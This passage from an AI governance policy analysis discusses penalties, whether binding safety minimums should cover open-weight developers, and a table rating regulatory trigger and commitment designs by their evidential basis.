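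Penalties can make this worse. In the laboratory, repeated fines used up money that groups needed to reach the final target. For large developers, the more likely problem is that penalties are too small. California's maximum penalty of $1 million is at most 0.2% of the annual revenue of any company that the main duties cover, so it is unlikely to drain a company's safety budget or change its plans. Withholding permission to release a model would be a stronger incentive and wouldn't take money from the safeguards.

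The hardest part is deciding which developers a minimum should cover. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that GLM-5.2 refused none of the hacking or hazardous biology tasks that the nonprofit SaferAI set it. In December 2026, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* found that an open-weight model had matched a closed model on three simulated networks, five months after the closed model's release in June. If a minimum leaves out open-weight developers, it protects the public from a given capability for only a few months. If it includes them, they need to have safeguards ready before they publish the weights, because they cannot add any afterwards.

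### What each judgement rests on

In the table below, "experiment" means a laboratory game tested the mechanism, though none of the games involved AI developers. "Theory" means the judgement follows from the lead-time rule or another model. "Analogy" means the judgement extends a few companies' past behaviour, or the result of a rather different game, to a new case.

| Design | Judgement | Basis |
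|---|---|---|
| Earlier trigger with a safety margin | Leaves enough time if the estimated pace is right | Theory |
| | Produces more false alarms the lower it is | Theory |
| | Companies may move it as models approach | Analogy |
| Graduated triggers | Reduce the cost of a false alarm | Theory |
| | Bring effort forward, in bursts before checkpoints | Experiment |
| | May begin with very easy steps | Analogy |
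| Safeguards due by a date | Need no proof of a capability | Theory |
| | Come too late if progress speeds up | Theory |
| | Concentrate effort just before the date | Experiment |
| Safeguards due unless the capability can be ruled out | Can take effect while test results are ambiguous | Analogy |
| | Lead to disputes over what the tests have excluded | Analogy |
| Short, frequent, reciprocal commitments | Raise total effort in games without a target | Experiment |
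| | Can stall because of one participant | Experiment |
| | Lose lead time whenever developers wait for each other | Theory |
| Binding minimums for all developers | Work better than minimums that nobody enforces | Experiment |
| | Reduce the reward for racing | Theory |
| | May drain small developers' resources | Analogy |
| | Protect for only a few months if they leave out open-weight developers | Theory |
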